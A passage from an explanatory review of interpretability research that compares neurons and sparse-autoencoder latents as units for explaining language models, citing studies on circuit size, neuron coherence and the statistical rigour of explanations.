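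The physics comparison works only for explanations that agree on every experiment, and the two algorithms for "A and B" predict different outputs when the stored variable changes. If each comes with a map fitted to the same few swaps, both can pass the test on those swaps, yet they may predict different results for an intervention that nobody has tried. Anyone who uses an explanation to control a model therefore needs to know on which inputs and interventions it has succeeded. If two explanations agree on all the cases that matter for a practical purpose, there is no need to choose between them.

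Researchers who do want a single explanation can set stricter tests. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* recommends accounting for all of a network's internal states and leaving out a part only after showing that it has no effect. Bushnaq and colleagues similarly require that an explanation still hold when an adversary chooses what to remove. Stricter tests would rule out some explanations, but there is no proof that they would always leave only one.

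Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, propose treating explanations as statistical estimates. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. The standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because it tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. Méloux and colleagues argue that interpretability has the same problem, since probes, SAEs and causal methods can all produce plausible explanations of random networks. They recommend stating the rival hypotheses and reporting how uncertain the choice between them is. For example, a study that reports the best score from many layers and token positions should compare it with the best score from the same search of a random network.

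### The older case for SAE latents

Interpretations also depend on the units researchers use to describe a network. Neurons are the obvious units for an MLP, but a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so many researchers gave up on them. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, suggested superposition as a cause of this mixing and used SAEs to look for better units.

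Early results for neurons were discouraging. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a 2026 essay in favour of neurons, Cammarata recalls that the median neuron in Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. A project Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. Similarly, *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that in AlexNet, an early image classifier, the directions along which activations vary most gave better explanations than neurons did.

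SAEs only approximate the activations. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimated that putting the best SAEs of the time into a language model's residual stream usually made its predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. The estimate extrapolates from general trends in how models improve with training. If it is roughly right, a circuit of SAE latents can leave out much of what the model learned in training.

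### Small circuits of neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that earlier studies used the wrong baseline. Those studies compared SAE latents with the individual numbers in an MLP's output. Those numbers have no special role, because each one mixes contributions from all the neurons, whereas the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately.

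The researchers tested this on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The parents", for example, the model should give "are" a higher probability than "is". They selected units on 300 pairs of sentences for each of four sentence types and tested them on 40 others. A good circuit had to be sufficient and necessary for the model to give the correct verb the higher probability.

Circuits of neurons were about a hundred times smaller than circuits made of the output numbers. When the researchers selected units by integrated gradients, a common way to estimate effects, the neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE latents. The gap closed when they switched to RelP, which Li and Subramani also used. About 200 neurons were then enough to pass both tests almost perfectly. The setup favored the SAEs, because their circuits could also include whatever the SAE had failed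 to reconstruct.

Agreement in short sentences is a simple behaviour, and a small circuit may still be hard to understand. Arora and colleagues also studied a task with an intermediate step, naming the capital of the state that contains a given city. They found small sets of neurons for steps such as going from the city to its state, and steering these neurons changed the model's answer. But such sets may vary a lot between examples, as Li and Subramani's circuits of neurons did.

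### What a neuron adds to the residual stream

A neuron can respond to unrelated inputs and still have a single effect on the model's output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes "John" both when the text is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of the inputs that activate this neuron does not mention John.

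In a study for Anthropic's Fellows Program, Shone and Dunlap interpreted neurons by their output vectors, using the J-lens, which converts a vector inside the model into a list of words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) explain in *Circuits Updates* that the lens averages the model's response to small changes over many token positions, some of which add a great deal of noise. Shone and Dunlap checked their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but these generally represented concepts related to the fact.

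The 1 per cent figure measures how coherent a neuron's output is. It gives little information about which inputs trigger the neuron, and these are essential to identifying a logical operation. An AND neuron and a pair of neurons that compute OR can share an output direction, and a lens applied to the output would then give the same words for both.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tests whether neurons are useful for prediction and control. Neurons chosen without labelled examples detected harmful text better than keyword searches did, though usually less well than trained classifiers. Steering models with neurons chosen this way worked about as well as using trained methods. These results support neurons as practical tools, but they don't show that neurons are the only correct units, because many different directions can steer a model.

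### Goodfire's study and Cammarata's hypothesis

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, makes a broader case for neurons. The researchers studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, whose layers contain many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that selects a few of them for each token. Setting the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations in the selected experts to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9 per cent. The researchers conclude that most of a neuron's influence comes from its strongest activations.

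They then traced which earlier neurons drive a given neuron and which later ones use its output, and sorted these patterns into groups they call modes. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. AI agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote short descriptions of them. Another model could use a description to predict with 95 per cent accuracy whether the neuron would be active in a passage. Simulating a neuron's strong activations from its description undid some of the damage from removing the neuron, 73 per cent of the estimated maximum.

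The 95 per cent figure comes from a comparison with random text. Someone who knows only that a neuron is about Colorado could do well on that test, since few random passages mention Colorado. A harder test would use passages that closely resemble the ones that activate the neuron, like the counterexamples on which the SAE "reasoning features" failed.

Cammarata, who also works at Goodfire, draws a more general conclusion but calls it a working hypothesis. In preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, roughly 90 per cent of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) had one main job, about 7 per cent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained. Cammarata cautions that these numbers depend on how many weak activations are included and on what counts as one job.

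According to the essay, many neurons that seem to combine unrelated things started by detecting one idea and extended to a related one. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain those letters. Cammarata also argues that the original evidence for superposition in image models was a mistake. An influential 2020 article, which Cammarata co-wrote, described a network that seemed to store a car feature in neurons for dogs, but Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination. Almost no neurons in the same network's last layer were interpretable, but 99 to 100 per cent were easy to interpret after changes to the architecture that kept the size and training data the same.

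If this is right, the result for AlexNet may reflect its old design more than a general weakness of neurons. But evidence from image models can't establish how language models work, and the estimate of 90 per cent for a language model is preliminary.

### Criticism of the case for neurons

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested 23 open models to see how many neurons each needs per token if its loss may rise by no more than 2.9 per cent. Within each of four families of ordinary, non-expert models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent. But the number of neurons went up:

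| Family | Range of sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Explaining how a large model predicts one token could involve hundreds of thousands of neurons, even if each neuron has a simple job. Explaining a specific behaviour may require far fewer, as it did for subject-verb agreement.

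inneratom-ai also points out that Goodfire left one part of the model untouched, an expert that processes every token. If this expert counts too, the model kept about 18 per cent of its active neurons in Goodfire's test, and not 7.8 per cent. Ranking all the neurons together brings the share it needs down to 12 per cent. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which sends similar tokens to the same expert. inneratom-ai has not run that check on Goodfire's model. The study measures how many neurons matter, not whether people can understand them, so it doesn't test the claim that 90 per cent have one main job.

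A 2.9 per cent rise in loss may also be larger than it sounds. Bushnaq argued, in criticising SAEs, that small changes in loss can correspond to large differences in the computing power needed to train a model. Converting changes in loss to computing power would be a useful check on the neuron experiments too.

How well an interpretation fits also depends on the text used to test it. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) replies to Goodfire that one purpose of interpretability is to predict how models behave in unfamiliar situations. A description that fits a neuron on ordinary text may fail on unusual prompts, where the neuron's weaker or rarer activations could matter more.

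### Directions between layers, neurons within them

The case for neurons may be compatible with superposition elsewhere in a model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream, which needs compression more, but not among neurons, where interference would cause too much noise. Linsefors also notes that Bushnaq and colleagues' method found fewer active pieces in a small model's MLPs than there were neurons. This view is a prediction about typical language models, since Hänni and colleagues prove that superposition among neurons is possible in principle, and some trained toy networks use it.

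On this view, researchers would still need directions to describe what passes between layers, such as the signal for "not", but could use neurons to describe how an MLP acts on it. The residual stream has no equivalent of neurons, so the choice of directions there remains open.

Even if researchers agreed to use neurons as the units, some questions of interpretation would remain. Someone who labelled neurons one at a time would describe the AND-like neuron that Feucht and colleagues found in Llama as a narrow rule about hours, and would miss the circle that it produces together with the other neurons in its group.
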